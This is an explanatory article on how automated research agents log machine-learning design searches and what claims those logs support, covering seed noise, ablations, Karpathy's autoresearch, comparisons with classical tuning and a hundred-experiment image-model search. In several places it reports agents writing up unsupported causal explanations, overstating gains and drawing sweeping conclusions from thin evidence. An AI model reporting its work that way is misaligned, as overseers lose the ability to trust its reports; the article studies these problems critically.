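# Reporting the search logs of automated research agents: local design revisions and claims of discovery

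## What a search log records and what can be claimed from it

Automated research agents are AI systems that propose, implement, run and interpret experiments with little or no human direction. Many design machine-learning models, where a computer can score each attempt in minutes or hours and an agent can try dozens or hundreds of variations. The search log is the record of those attempts. When the search ends, someone (often the agent) writes up the best design, states how much it improves on the starting point, and usually gives a reason why it works. How much of that account the log can support depends on what it records and how the agent chose what to keep.

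A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by running the program on many examples and correcting its errors. The design is the set of choices made before training starts, such as how the parts of the model connect, how large they are, how fast the numbers change, and how long training lasts. A search over designs trains a new model for each design and measures its performance on examples that were not used in training.

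### The loop

*Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) describes the common cycle in four steps. The agent reads the best training script so far. It proposes new values for some of the settings, with a one-sentence hypothesis. The system applies the change to a working copy and trains for 300 seconds. It keeps the change if the model then predicts unseen text better than the current best, and discards it otherwise. Each run has thirty of these cycles.

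Each version that the agent tries is a candidate, defined by its parent version and the change made to that parent. The agent compares each candidate with the incumbent, which is the best version so far. A candidate that beats the incumbent replaces it, so the final design is a series of accumulated changes, and the agent tested each change only in combination with the ones it had already accepted.

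Logs of longer searches contain more writing. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one language model ran about a hundred experiments on an image classifier. Before each run, the agent recorded its motivation, the literature it drew on, the exact change, and the size and computing budget. Afterwards, it added the score, the difference from the incumbent, and a short interpretation. The agent undid rejected changes in the code, but their entries stayed in the log.

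### Seed noise and a small invented log

A number called the random seed sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples, so the same code gives a different score with a different seed. The spread of those scores is called seed noise. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one image classifier with 500 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracies near 90.5% were as common as accuracies near 91.0%, so a half-point difference between two designs could come from the seed alone. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that seeds that score well on one set of test data score no better than average on a second, so a high score from one seed does not show that the model is better.

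*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats reruns of an unchanged recipe as the control condition, because they show "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all". The error bar that papers usually print covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. In that work, a benchmark of 1,000 questions implied an error of ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

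In an invented search log, the baseline scores 80.0%, and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.3 points. The agent tries five candidates, running each once.

| Candidate | Parent | Score | Change from parent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | baseline | none (out of memory) | none | dropped |
| B | baseline | 79.1 | −0.9 | reverted |
| C | baseline | 80.2 | +0.2 | kept |
| D | C | 81.5 | +1.3 | kept |
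| E | D | 81.4 | −0.1 | reverted |

Every comparison in the table sets one noisy run against another, so the noise of both counts. For independent runs the variances add, and the standard deviation of the difference is

√(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 points.

C's gain of 0.2 is about half of that, which is what two runs of identical code would routinely produce. D's gain of 1.3 is about three times it. B's loss is about twice it, and E's is a quarter of it. (If the baseline figure were an average over many seeds, its own noise would nearly vanish and the yardstick for B and C would shrink toward 0.3. C would still fall inside it.)

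### What happened to a candidate, and what the agent did about it

A failed candidate gave no valid measurement. Candidate A ran out of memory, so the quality of the idea is unknown. A regressed candidate, such as B, ran properly but scored worse than its parent. A retained candidate is one that the agent's acceptance rule kept as the new incumbent. Some candidates, such as C and E, are too close to call, whether the rule accepted or rejected them. C went into the final design and E did not, based on differences of 0.2 and 0.1 points that carry almost no information.

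The measurement and the decision therefore need separate fields. A log with only "kept" and "discarded" records A, B and E all as discarded. An agent that rereads it may avoid A's idea for the rest of the search, though the idea might have fit into memory with a smaller batch of examples. The agent may also count E as evidence against a change that could well be harmless or even useful. C and D are both recorded as kept, so they look like discoveries of equal standing.

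Several recent systems distinguish outcomes more finely. *EvoCast* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system for forecasting models. The system records each candidate as accepted, rejected, unstable or failed. An unstable candidate improved in a single run but did not pass a later check over several seeds, and the record includes both results. A rejected candidate counts as a valid negative result for its hypothesis. For a failed candidate, the system stores the stage at which it broke, the cause and the attempted repairs, and later rounds treat this as information about engineering risk, not the merit of the idea.

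In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) use an agent to develop spacecraft control policies. They record successful runs in one file and every proposal, including invalid ones and crashes, in another. Their program first measures seed noise by running a fixed baseline several times, then labels each new run "confirmed", "within noise" or "regressed", with one standard deviation of seed noise as the threshold. For the invented log, that threshold would be 0.3 points, and a rerun of identical code would outscore the first run by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The label is a quick guide for the search, and Jain and Linares do not base any reported result on it.

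*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), in which a team of agents shares one incumbent, uses a stricter gate. An improvement of more than twice the seed noise is accepted immediately. A smaller one needs a second run with a new seed, and both runs must beat the incumbent; candidates that fail are logged as "near-misses". Under this rule D passes immediately and C has to run again. The second run is a weaker filter than it may seem, because a candidate with code identical to the incumbent's would still beat it in both runs one time in three. It is still better than no filter, because after one false promotion every later comparison uses a corrupted baseline, a problem Gao and colleagues call "champion pollution". For example, if D's 81.5 was a lucky draw from a design that averages 81.1, then E, at 81.4, may be the better design, and the loop has reverted it.

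Close results also become more common as a search goes on. *Rehearse* (2026) examined the logs of an agent system called AutoSOTA and found that 70% of proposed changes improved the score in the first two iterations, against 43% from the sixth iteration onward. Among the changes that helped, the average improvement fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. A log that cannot mark a result as too close to call is therefore least informative late in a run.

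### Four levels of claim

Take the sentence "D is a better design". It can mean four different things, and each asks for more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that D scored 81.5% in this run. The log alone is enough to establish this if it identifies the code, seed, data and metric.

D's gain is real if, on average, D would beat the baseline again with fresh seeds by more than seed noise explains. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) shows that a gain can be real even when the score recorded during the search overstates it. The system designed neural networks that have to respect a physical equation, and the researchers retrained two of its configurations ten times each. One had reached an error of 6.61 × 10⁻⁴ during the search, lower than in any of its ten retrainings. The other's search result was close to its later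 average. Both cut the baseline's error by more than two orders of magnitude on average. Picking the best entry of a log favors lucky runs, so D's score, the highest of five, may also overstate its average performance.

Jain and Linares deal with this by rerunning the top few configurations on seeds that the search never used. They report the mean of the new runs and accept a gain only if that mean beats the baseline's by at least two standard deviations of seed noise. On a rendezvous task, the margin was about fifteen standard deviations. New seeds do not help, though, if the gain is specific to the selection set, which is the data used to score candidates and decide which to keep. Checking for that requires held-out data, which have never influenced such a choice. In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that most systems use a single score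 both to steer the search and to certify its result, and they argue for a protected test that never feeds back into the search. They predict that this would reduce false discoveries and propose an experiment to test the prediction.

A component effect is a narrower claim, that a particular change produced the gain, and it is harder to support. The usual evidence is an ablation, which compares the design with and without one part while everything else stays fixed. Comparing D with C is an ablation if D's edit really was a single change, though each design was run only once. But nobody ran D's change without C's, so the log cannot show whether D's change depends on C's, or whether C's change contributes anything to the final 81.5.

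Removing parts one at a time can also mislead, because a component's effect depends on what else is in the design. When Jain and Linares tested their rendezvous policy this way, five of the agent's edits proved necessary and four appeared to have no effect. But the result got worse when they removed all four together, and they kept the full recipe.

An improvement may come from a new idea or from tuning hyperparameters, the numerical settings of training such as its speed. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) compared an agent that could change anything with the same agent restricted to hyperparameters. On a benchmark called ATAT, the unrestricted agent's headline improvement was 0.8%, but its average over four runs was 0.5%, with an equally large standard deviation. Tuning alone gave 0.2%. With this much variation between runs, the results do not establish that any new idea helped.

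The strongest claim is about mechanism, that the change works for a particular reason which also holds elsewhere. Suppose D's edit added a gate that lets the model ignore part of its input, and the agent writes that the gate filters out noise. If so, the gain should grow on noisier data and shrink on clean data. A rival explanation is that the gate helped only by making the model larger, in which case any extra layer of the same size should work as well. Both explanations fit the 81.5 equally well, and nothing in the log distinguishes them.

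A mechanism claim explains why a change works and predicts its effect outside the run that produced it. Most entries in a search log support only a local design revision, which is a change kept because it improved on its parent on one metric, for one task, at one model size and budget. More seeds and an ablation can turn a local revision into a well-established component effect, but the effect is still local. Safdar and Saadeldin found that several training settings that helped their model on a small benchmark hurt it on a larger one, and they recommend treating such settings as "locally valid" until someone retests them.

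Usage in the field is looser than the definitions above. Xu and colleagues remove parts of a baseline model one by one and describe the resulting score changes as mechanism-level evidence of why the model works on its task. Under those definitions, the changes are component effects measured on one dataset. They help in deciding which parts of the model to leave unchanged, but they do not yet support predictions about another task.

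### Explanations before and after agents

All of these confusions predate agents. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticized papers by human researchers for presenting speculation as explanation. Their main example is batch normalization, a widely used technique that rescales the signals between the layers of a network. The paper that introduced it attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift of those signals during training, but did not specify how to measure the shift. Later authors repeated this explanation as fact, although other work suggested that it might be wrong.

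Lipton and Steinhardt's second complaint was that papers often failed to identify where a gain came from. Authors proposed several tweaks at once without proper ablations, so readers could not tell which of them mattered. They cite Melis and colleagues, who showed that a series of improvements attributed to new architectures were due to better tuning. The LSTM, hardly modified since 1997, performed best once it was properly tuned. Lipton and Steinhardt include their own papers in the criticism. They also say that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. Leech and colleagues have since catalogued many questionable practices in machine learning, most of them well short of fraud.

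An agent may run hundreds of trials, each of which gives a lucky score another chance to become the incumbent, and few readers will check the whole log. For claims about mechanism, it matters more that the same system proposes a modification, interprets the result, and then uses that interpretation as background for its next proposal. In AutoScientists, after a new incumbent appears, an analyst agent has to name the property that made the change work and propose another change that shares it. This is a sensible, low-effort way to generate ideas, but it also adds a causal explanation to the record after every success, before anyone has tested it.

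Some designs reduce these problems. Xu and colleagues use ordinary program code rather than the language model to select which candidates to promote, and they give the agent that writes the final report only frozen results. Jain and Linares require an expected mechanism and a numerical failure prediction before each run, which at least fixes the explanation before the score is known.

Accurate records do not guarantee sound conclusions, however. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the engineering and wrote up the results. The unpublished papers' authors reviewed the two manuscripts, and both were clear rejections, though the reviewers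 were not blind and the sample is tiny. Kirgis and colleagues checked the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. But one agent had made what its reviewer called "a huge leap" by testing a few signals inside a model, finding none that worked, and concluding that no useful signal existed.

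## Autoresearch: kept, discarded and crashed experiments

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a small code repository that lets a coding agent run experiments on a language model overnight. Its log has five columns and one row per experiment. Other people have since reused the experiment loop and the log format for different problems, so their logs have the same gaps.

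### Three files and a five-minute run

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) has three main files. The agent must not change prepare.py, which prepares the data and contains the evaluation code, so every score in a session comes from the same test. The agent edits only train.py, which holds the model and the training procedure in about 630 lines. The human writes program.md, a page of plain-English instructions.

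*Bilevel Autoresearch* describes the autoresearch cycle, in which an agent makes an edit, trains for five minutes, then keeps or reverts the edit. The agent can run about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

The score is the number of bits per byte (bpb) that the model needs to encode a sample of validation text:

bpb = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(tᵢ)

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token (a short piece of text), and B is the length of the sample in bytes. A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps scores comparable between models that split text into tokens of different sizes.

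Each run lasts five minutes whatever the agent changes, so a slower model gets fewer training steps. Karpathy fixed the time so that all candidates compete on equal terms and the search finds the best model for the machine it runs on. As a result, scores from different machines are not comparable. A participant in hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, also worried that a change that speeds up learning in the first five minutes may make the model worse in a longer run.

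### What survives of a discarded candidate

| Column | What the agent writes | What a reader may still need |
|---|---|---|
| commit | an identifier for the saved code | the code itself |
| val_bpb | the validation score | the seed, and the spread between repeat runs |
| memory_gb | memory used | the machine and the running time |
| status | keep, discard or crash | the reason for the decision |
| description | a short phrase about the change | the exact edit, and why the agent tried it |

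The log has no column for a candidate's parent, but the agent always edits the incumbent, so the parent is the most recent earlier row marked "keep". Karpathy's agent uses the same rule to compute the change in score for its session reports.

The code is harder to recover. The agent saves each edit as a commit in git, a version-control program, before it trains the model. When it discards a candidate, it resets the branch to the previous commit. The discarded commit is then no longer part of the branch, so anyone who downloads the branch does not receive it. By default, git keeps the commit on the original machine for about a month, after which routine clean-up can delete it.

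*Autoresearch*, a guide to the codebase, lists the log among the files that git ignores, so the log isn't shared with the code either. Resetting the code therefore leaves the rows about failures untouched, but a person who downloads the branch gets the retained changes in order, with no sign that the agent tried anything else. Unless someone publishes the log separately, a search with 15 successes in 83 attempts looks the same as one with 15 in 15.

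Soon after a candidate is discarded, all that remains of it is a score, a memory figure and a short description in the log. "Add 5% warmup" is enough to rebuild a one-line edit, but a similar phrase would not be enough to rebuild fifty lines of new code. Crashed experiments leave even less information. According to *karpathy/autoresearch*, a reader's notes on the instructions, the agent tries a few repairs and then gives up. The log shows whether the idea needed too much memory or the code had a typing error only if the agent included this in the description. One modified version, *auto log research*, adds measurements from every training step and written research notes, which would answer many of these questions.

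### What the published sessions establish

Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces a chart of an early session with 83 experiments and 15 kept changes. Its caption reads, "Every green dot helped. Every gray dot was correctly discarded." The chart cannot support that, because it shows only that each green dot scored better than the incumbent when the agent tried it, which is the weakest of the four claims. One of the green dots was the 5% warmup, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training.

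On March 8 the agent posted the report of another session, in which 126 experiments lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes the log of a session that ran for 10.5 hours on one chip, which is how long 126 five-minute runs take. One participant in the discussion asked what such an improvement means in practice. The lower score means that the model needs 2.8% fewer bits, and that the typical probability it gives to the correct next byte rises from about 50.1% to 51.1%.

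The agent began by applying several changes from an earlier session, including a smaller batch size and a deeper model, so the session also served as a partial retest. Its report lists some earlier findings as confirmed, but others failed. A participant quoted lines from the report stating that the 5% warmup "did NOT reproduce" and that "These things are fragile." The participant also quoted the line "Seed 137 also didn't help here", though any gain from a new seed is noise by definition.

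The participant who quoted these lines blamed the wording of the agent's instructions. That could explain why the agent tries different things in different sessions, but not why the same change helps in one and fails in the next. Simpler explanations are that single runs are noisy or that the effect depends on the other changes in place at the time, but readers cannot tell from the log which is right. Prime Intellect, a company that later ran agents on a similar speed contest, gave them a slightly inflated estimate of seed noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting the estimate, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results.

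Another participant asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. The agent uses that set to select which changes to keep, so it is not held-out data. Bespoke Labs later built a benchmark, AutoResearchExam, around this distinction. Agents see a validation score while they work, and a hidden test measures how well their solutions generalize. For the March 8 session, the score of 0.9697 is established. The total gain is probably real, because some of its parts had worked before. How much each retained change contributed is mostly unknown.

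The better-known result has stronger evidence. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes worth keeping. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) adds that the search used a 12-layer model and that Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer one. The time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

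nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the record of that contest, contains repeat runs for both recipes. The yardstick is CORE, a combined score over 22 language tests, and GPT-2's is 0.2565. Karpathy ran the old recipe seven times. The scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, with a standard deviation of about 0.0052, and three of the seven fell short of GPT-2. Five runs of the new recipe averaged 0.2690, against 0.2571 for the old one. If the new runs vary as much as the old, the standard error of the difference is

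√(0.0052²/7 + 0.0052²/5) ≈ 0.003,

and the difference of 0.012 is about four times that. The new recipe also got there with less training. Karpathy cut the ratio of training tokens to model parameters from 9.5 to 8.7, about 8%, and that accounts for most of the time saved.

So the 20 changes together produced a real gain, and it carried over to a model twice as deep. Most search logs cannot support that much. But this does not show that every change contributes, because the leaderboard compares the full set of changes with none of them. Prime Intellect removed components one at a time from the best recipe of one of its agents and let the agent retune some settings. The record improved by about 20 training steps because some of the components had been harmful.

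The transfer also doesn't explain why any change works. Batch size shows how much such a finding can depend on the setup. In the early session, the agent halved the number of tokens per training step from 524,000 to 262,000 and recorded the reason as "more steps", which makes sense when training stops after five minutes. A month earlier, Karpathy had set a leaderboard record by doubling the batch size to about a million tokens, because the 26-layer model in that run trained better with larger batches. Both changes improved the score where they were made, but neither holds as a general rule about batch size.

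METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, lists the speed-up among "anecdotes about autonomous contributions" to AI research. The speed-up is well measured, but "anecdote" seems a fair description of it as evidence about AI progress.

### The objection that this is only tuning

In hopechong's thread, one commenter wrote that most of the autoresearch trend "boils down to reinventing hyper-parameter tuning". Researchers have automated that task for years with methods such as Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next settings. Karpathy called the commenter's view "wrong and short-sighted", replying that the agent learns as it goes, can use tools, and can change the code in any way. He also conceded that without more specific instructions it "seems to currently default to something resembling hyperparameter tuning", and that he had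 briefly considered the name "autotune".

Another commenter replied that this was the theory, but that in practice Bayesian optimization would have found most of the agent's changes much faster. The early chart does show changes of the kind such a method can search for, since eleven of those retained give new values to existing settings. They adjust the batch size, two learning rates, the warmup and cooldown periods, the model's depth and width, how far back its attention layers look (three changes), an initial value, and a constant in its position encoding.

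Karpathy's best counterexample came from a second round, which cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. He told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, an existing project with the same kind of contest. The agent did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote new architectural code, some of which helped, including a "smear gate" and a "backout" skip connection. These are real architectural changes, but a human told the agent where to find the ideas, so they show that it can adapt and test a known design, not that it can invent one.

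Some critics called the project a rediscovery of older automated methods. Kahn reports Karpathy's reply that neural architecture search "as it existed then" was "totally useless by comparison", which is a claim about performance that an experiment can test.

### The agent against classical algorithms

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine search methods on Karpathy's task. Each search had 24 hours of training time, divided into five-minute trials, and the researchers ran each method with three seeds. A program extracted 14 settings from train.py, including the depth, batch size and learning rates, and the researchers chose the allowed range for each. Most methods could change only these settings, but one version of the agent could rewrite the whole file.

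The classical algorithm TPE estimates which settings are common among good trials and rare among bad ones, and samples those settings more often. CMA-ES, also classical, draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over all the settings and gradually shifts and reshapes that distribution towards better scores. The researchers also built a hybrid, Centaur. On 30% of its trials, CMA-ES passes its proposal and internal state to a language model, which can override the proposal and nearly always does. CMA-ES updates its distribution using every result, including those from overrides.

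| Method | Can change | Best bpb (mean ± s.d.) | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | any code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | any code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
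| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

When both tuned the same 14 settings, the classical algorithms clearly beat the agent, which barely improved on the starting score of about 0.991 and did worse than random search. The agent made very small changes from one trial to the next and settled early. It did much better when it could edit the code.

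Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to classical methods but does not close it. With Opus 4.6, their results are closer to a tie, since the agent trails TPE by 0.0002 and the standard error of that difference is about 0.002 with three searches each. Centaur's lead over TPE is equally uncertain with the smaller model. With Opus 4.6, that lead is a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive for three searches.

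Their agent also had handicaps that Karpathy's does not. It had no tools and could not look anything up, and its instructions were to prefer a small gain from deleting code to a large one from adding complexity, while the classical algorithms optimized only the score. Still, the commenter's prediction holds up reasonably well for the default behavior. With Qwen3.5-27B, the classical methods reached a similar score about four times faster than the code-editing agent, and Opus 4.6, a frontier model of early 2026, only matched them.

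The study compares the restricted and unrestricted agents to separate tuning from other changes. This comparison measures the value of access to the code, which is not quite the value of new architecture. An agent that can edit the whole file can invent a layer, but it can also adjust a number that was not on the list of 14, as Karpathy's agent did with the position encoding.

The researchers gave every out-of-memory trial a score of 100, far worse than any real result, so that the algorithms would learn to avoid such settings. TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid them, but two versions of LLAMBO, a method in which a language model predicts how settings will perform, ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search. The version with the 61% rate hid failed trials from the predictor. The two versions also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that it helps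 to show failures to the system that plans the next trial.

Giving failed candidates an artificial score of 100 works for an optimizer, but in an archive it would make them look like candidates that ran and performed terribly. Crashes also inflate the number of experiments, because each takes less than 30 seconds. The version of LLAMBO with more failures ran about 629 trials per search, compared with 317 for TPE, but produced fewer valid results, roughly 245 compared with 282.

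### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam video

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues the opposite. Two agents, running Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments over 27 days, designing models to detect collisions in dashcam clips. Each design combined a backbone (an existing network that turns video frames into numbers), an encoder that relates the frames over time, a way of pooling the results, and the usual training settings. Li defines a set of 108,000 possible combinations, made from six backbones, five encoders, four pooling methods and the choices for training.

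To separate architecture from tuning, Li grouped the experiments by backbone and encoder and calculated

η² = variation between groups / total variation.

The result was 0.94, and Li concludes that architecture explains 94% of the variation in performance and tuning only 6%.

That figure depends heavily on which experiments the agents ran. When Li drew equal numbers from each group, it fell to 50%. Among experiments with the best backbone, V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained 3.5%. Most of the architecture effect therefore comes from choosing V-JEPA 2, which was trained on video, over alternatives that were mostly trained on still images.

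A more basic problem is that η² reflects differences among the available backbones, not the agent's skill at choosing them. If some backbones suit the task far better than others, any search that tries them all, even a random one, will find that the backbone matters. In Li's check on a second dataset, architecture accounted for 75% of the variation across 31 randomly sampled designs. Li takes this as confirmation of "genuine architecture discovery", although no agent chose the designs.

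A comparison with random search gives better evidence about the agents. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, against 0.965 for random designs. However, the agents' count starts after the last of several bug fixes, when they already had weeks of results to draw on, while the random search started from nothing. These scores also cannot be on the same scale as the study's headline result, a best score of 0.9245. The clearest case of the agents going beyond the original design space is a design that joined the outputs of three backbones. They tried over 50 variants, and the best came tenth.

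The bugs matter more for anyone who wants to use the log. For part of the campaign, the code ignored the requested loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors in training) and always used one pooling method, whatever the configuration said. A separate error caused 8,730 experiments to be scored on contaminated data. (Li also counts 3,003 experiments after the last fix, and the two numbers together exceed the total.) The agents did not notice that the code was ignoring their settings, and humans found the errors. Even the weakest claim fails for the affected rows, because the recorded design is not the one that produced the score. Only 1,337 of the 10,469 experiments have configuration records complete enough for Li's analysis of components.

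The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because they define architecture and tuning differently. Ferreira and colleagues count the number of layers and the attention pattern as hyperparameters because both are chosen from a fixed list. By that standard, Li's choice among six backbones is tuning too. Ferreira and colleagues also compare how soon different methods find a good design, while Li measures which choices affect the score most. An agent could be slower than TPE on a task where the backbone determines nearly all of the score. Li ran TPE only on designs that the agents had already chosen, so it is unclear whether a classical algorithm given the same options would have found V-JEPA 2 sooner.

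## A hundred-experiment search for a channel-attention image model

Karpathy's agent records a short phrase about each experiment. In the run that Safdar and Saadeldin published in August 2026, the agent made one change per experiment and filled in seven fields for each experiment, most of them before training began. The run took about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). The published table has scores for 111 experiments, enough to check many of the paper's conclusions.

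The agent had to improve an image classifier built on channel attention. Such a model turns a picture into feature maps, called channels, each showing where one feature (an edge, say, or a furry texture) appears. Ordinary "spatial" attention compares positions in the picture and mixes information between them, while channel attention does the same with whole feature maps. El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues (2021) proposed a well-known version in *XCiT*. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of positions, while that of spatial attention grows with the square of that number. Safdar and Saadeldin banned spatial attention from the model. Most published techniques for this kind of model rely on spatial attention, so the agent could not simply reuse a published design.

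### Seven fields, most of them written in advance

Each entry has an identifier and title, a motivation, a literature basis, the exact change, a budget, a result and a status. In the motivation, the agent explains in two or three sentences what it will test and why now. From the second phase on, it must also cite a specific source or say that the idea is its own extrapolation. The budget includes an estimate of the running time, and the status shows whether the agent kept the change.

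Unlike the records Jain and Linares require, the template does not include a numerical prediction. Safdar and Saadeldin briefly dropped the template to save tokens and report that the agent's decisions got measurably worse, but don't give the measurement.

The template has no field for the random seed and no status for a crash. The last ImageNet experiment crashed at startup because the model contained a parameter it never used. The agent fixed the problem and resubmitted the job, and the published table shows only the final score. The cluster received about 150 jobs, of which about 130 ran for five minutes or more. Six numbers in the sequence of experiments have no row. Failed candidates are therefore almost absent from the table, though one row may record a failure. Its ImageNet score is 62.93%, nearly 15 points below the incumbent, while no other candidate in that phase lost much more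 than half a point. The row's status, "discarded", doesn't show whether the idea was terrible or the code had a bug.

Some decisions are also puzzling. The agent discarded the first CIFAR-100 candidate in the table, P2-H2, even though it scored 84.11%, 2.77 points above the baseline and better than anything the agent kept in that phase. A longer training run might explain the score, since the titles of several later entries specify 100 epochs (passes through the training data), but the table has no column for reasons. On CIFAR-10, the agent kept one change for a gain of 0.01 points and rejected another with the same gain.

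In a third case, the agent tried larger kernels (the windows over which a layer combines neighboring positions) and rejected them. Seven experiments later it "verified" the original size and gained 0.25 points. Safdar and Saadeldin call this a "fix", and the next entry refers to a "clean base". Part of the rejected edit may have stayed in the code. If so, the log lists the wrong parent for the entries in between. Readers can look for the reasons in the full log, which is in the supplementary material.

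### What the humans did

Safdar and Saadeldin also list their own interventions in nine entries. They wrote the research brief, told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job, gave it access to papers, moved it to harder data, pointed out a plateau, and stopped the run. By their account, the agent made every tactical decision.

Two of the entries affect how to read the results. When the run moved to CIFAR-100, the humans told the agent to re-tune its training settings, so it did not notice on its own that the old settings no longer suited the task. Before the ImageNet phase, they gave it a list of five research directions, including low-rank attention (which compares a smaller set of summary channels) and "funnelling" (extra stages that shrink the spatial grid). The agent tried versions of all five. The two changes it kept in that phase were both forms of low-rank attention, the first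 inside a funnel.

The paper's appendix adds to the list, although the list is described as complete. The humans wrote a script to stop the agent from training on the cluster's login computer, and another to simplify the messages it received about queued jobs. During active phases, they also spent one to two hours a day on oversight, "monitoring for autonomy failures and unblocking". They did not choose a hypothesis for the agent in any of this work, but they supervised it more than nine entries over ten weeks suggest.

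### Results by phase

| Phase | Data | Scored experiments | Kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 42 | 15 (36%) | 69.67% → 95.10% |
| 1b | CIFAR-10 | 21 | 8 (38%) | 95.10% → 96.59% |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 | 31 | 10 (32%) | 81.34% → 83.37% |
| 3 | ImageNet | 17 | 2 (12%) | 77.65% → 77.91% |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes instead of ten. ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The scoring images were used to choose which changes to keep, so they are a selection set, although the brief describes them as held-out.

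In Phase 1, the agent kept four of its first six changes and five of the next seven, then only six of the remaining 29, with an average gain of 0.17 points. Safdar and Saadeldin call this last stretch saturation.

Nobody measured seed noise for this model, but a later paper provides a rough guide. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *A Case for Axis-Decoupled, Channel-Primary Vision Transformers without Auxiliary Modules*, trained several related models, called ADViT, with three seeds each. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviations ranged from 0.07 to 0.16 points. The pooled standard deviation is about 0.12 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.17 points for the difference between two runs.

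Of the 23 changes that the agent kept on CIFAR-10, 14 gained less than that. Seven gained more than twice as much, accounting for 25.31 of the 26.92 points of total improvement. The total is therefore too large for seed variation to explain, but most of the individual "improvements" in the log are not. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* reports 0.20 for a different network, and slightly fewer changes would stand out by that figure.

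The brief suggested testing the design with multiple seeds, but the agent never proposed it. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this to "success-chasing", a preference for ideas close to the last one that worked. The acceptance rule alone may explain it, because a typical run took about two and a half hours and repeating the current best design would produce no new change to keep.

The ImageNet result is the weakest of the four. The search gained 0.26 points over eighteen hypotheses (one of which has no row), but the model also grew by 20%, from 22.15 million to 26.57 million parameters. Nobody tested whether enlarging the old design by 20% would do as well. The text attributes the entire gain to the second accepted change and calls it the larger of the two, but the log shows 0.14 points for the first and 0.12 for the second.

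### A feedforward layer worth 21.41 points, or 1.07

A feedforward layer is a small network that combines the channels at each position separately. Transformers like this one normally have a feedforward layer after every attention layer, but the starting model's channel-attention blocks had none. This design had a precedent. Six months earlier, *CAViT* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) had proposed replacing feedforward layers with channel attention, in a model that also kept spatial attention.

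The agent's first experiment put the feedforward layers back, and accuracy rose from 69.67% to 91.08%. The attribution table in the August paper therefore attributes 21.41 of the 26.92 points gained on CIFAR-10, or 79.5%, to these layers. But near the end of Phase 1, the agent tested a model without them, and it scored 94.03%, only 1.07 points below the incumbent.

Safdar and Saadeldin describe this test as removing the feedforward layer, but the log entry is titled "Deep pure CA" (CA is channel attention), which suggests that the agent also added attention layers. If so, the 1.07-point drop comes from replacing feedforward layers with more attention layers, and removing them without adding any might cause a larger drop. The published table doesn't list each candidate's size, so the two models may also differ in parameter count.

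Model size also complicates the first number. The model grew from 1.72 million to 5.99 million parameters over Phase 1, about three and a half times, and the feedforward layers account for some unknown part of that growth. Size probably doesn't explain most of the 21-point gain, though. One of the ADViT models has feedforward layers, no spatial attention and only 1.9 million parameters, and it reached 94.47% on CIFAR-10. Its design and training differ, but it shows that a channel-attention model of roughly the starting size can score well above 70%. The agent's second experiment kept the feedforward layers only in the last of the model's three stages and still scored 89.97%, so the layers in that stage alone supplied 20.30 of the 21.41 points.

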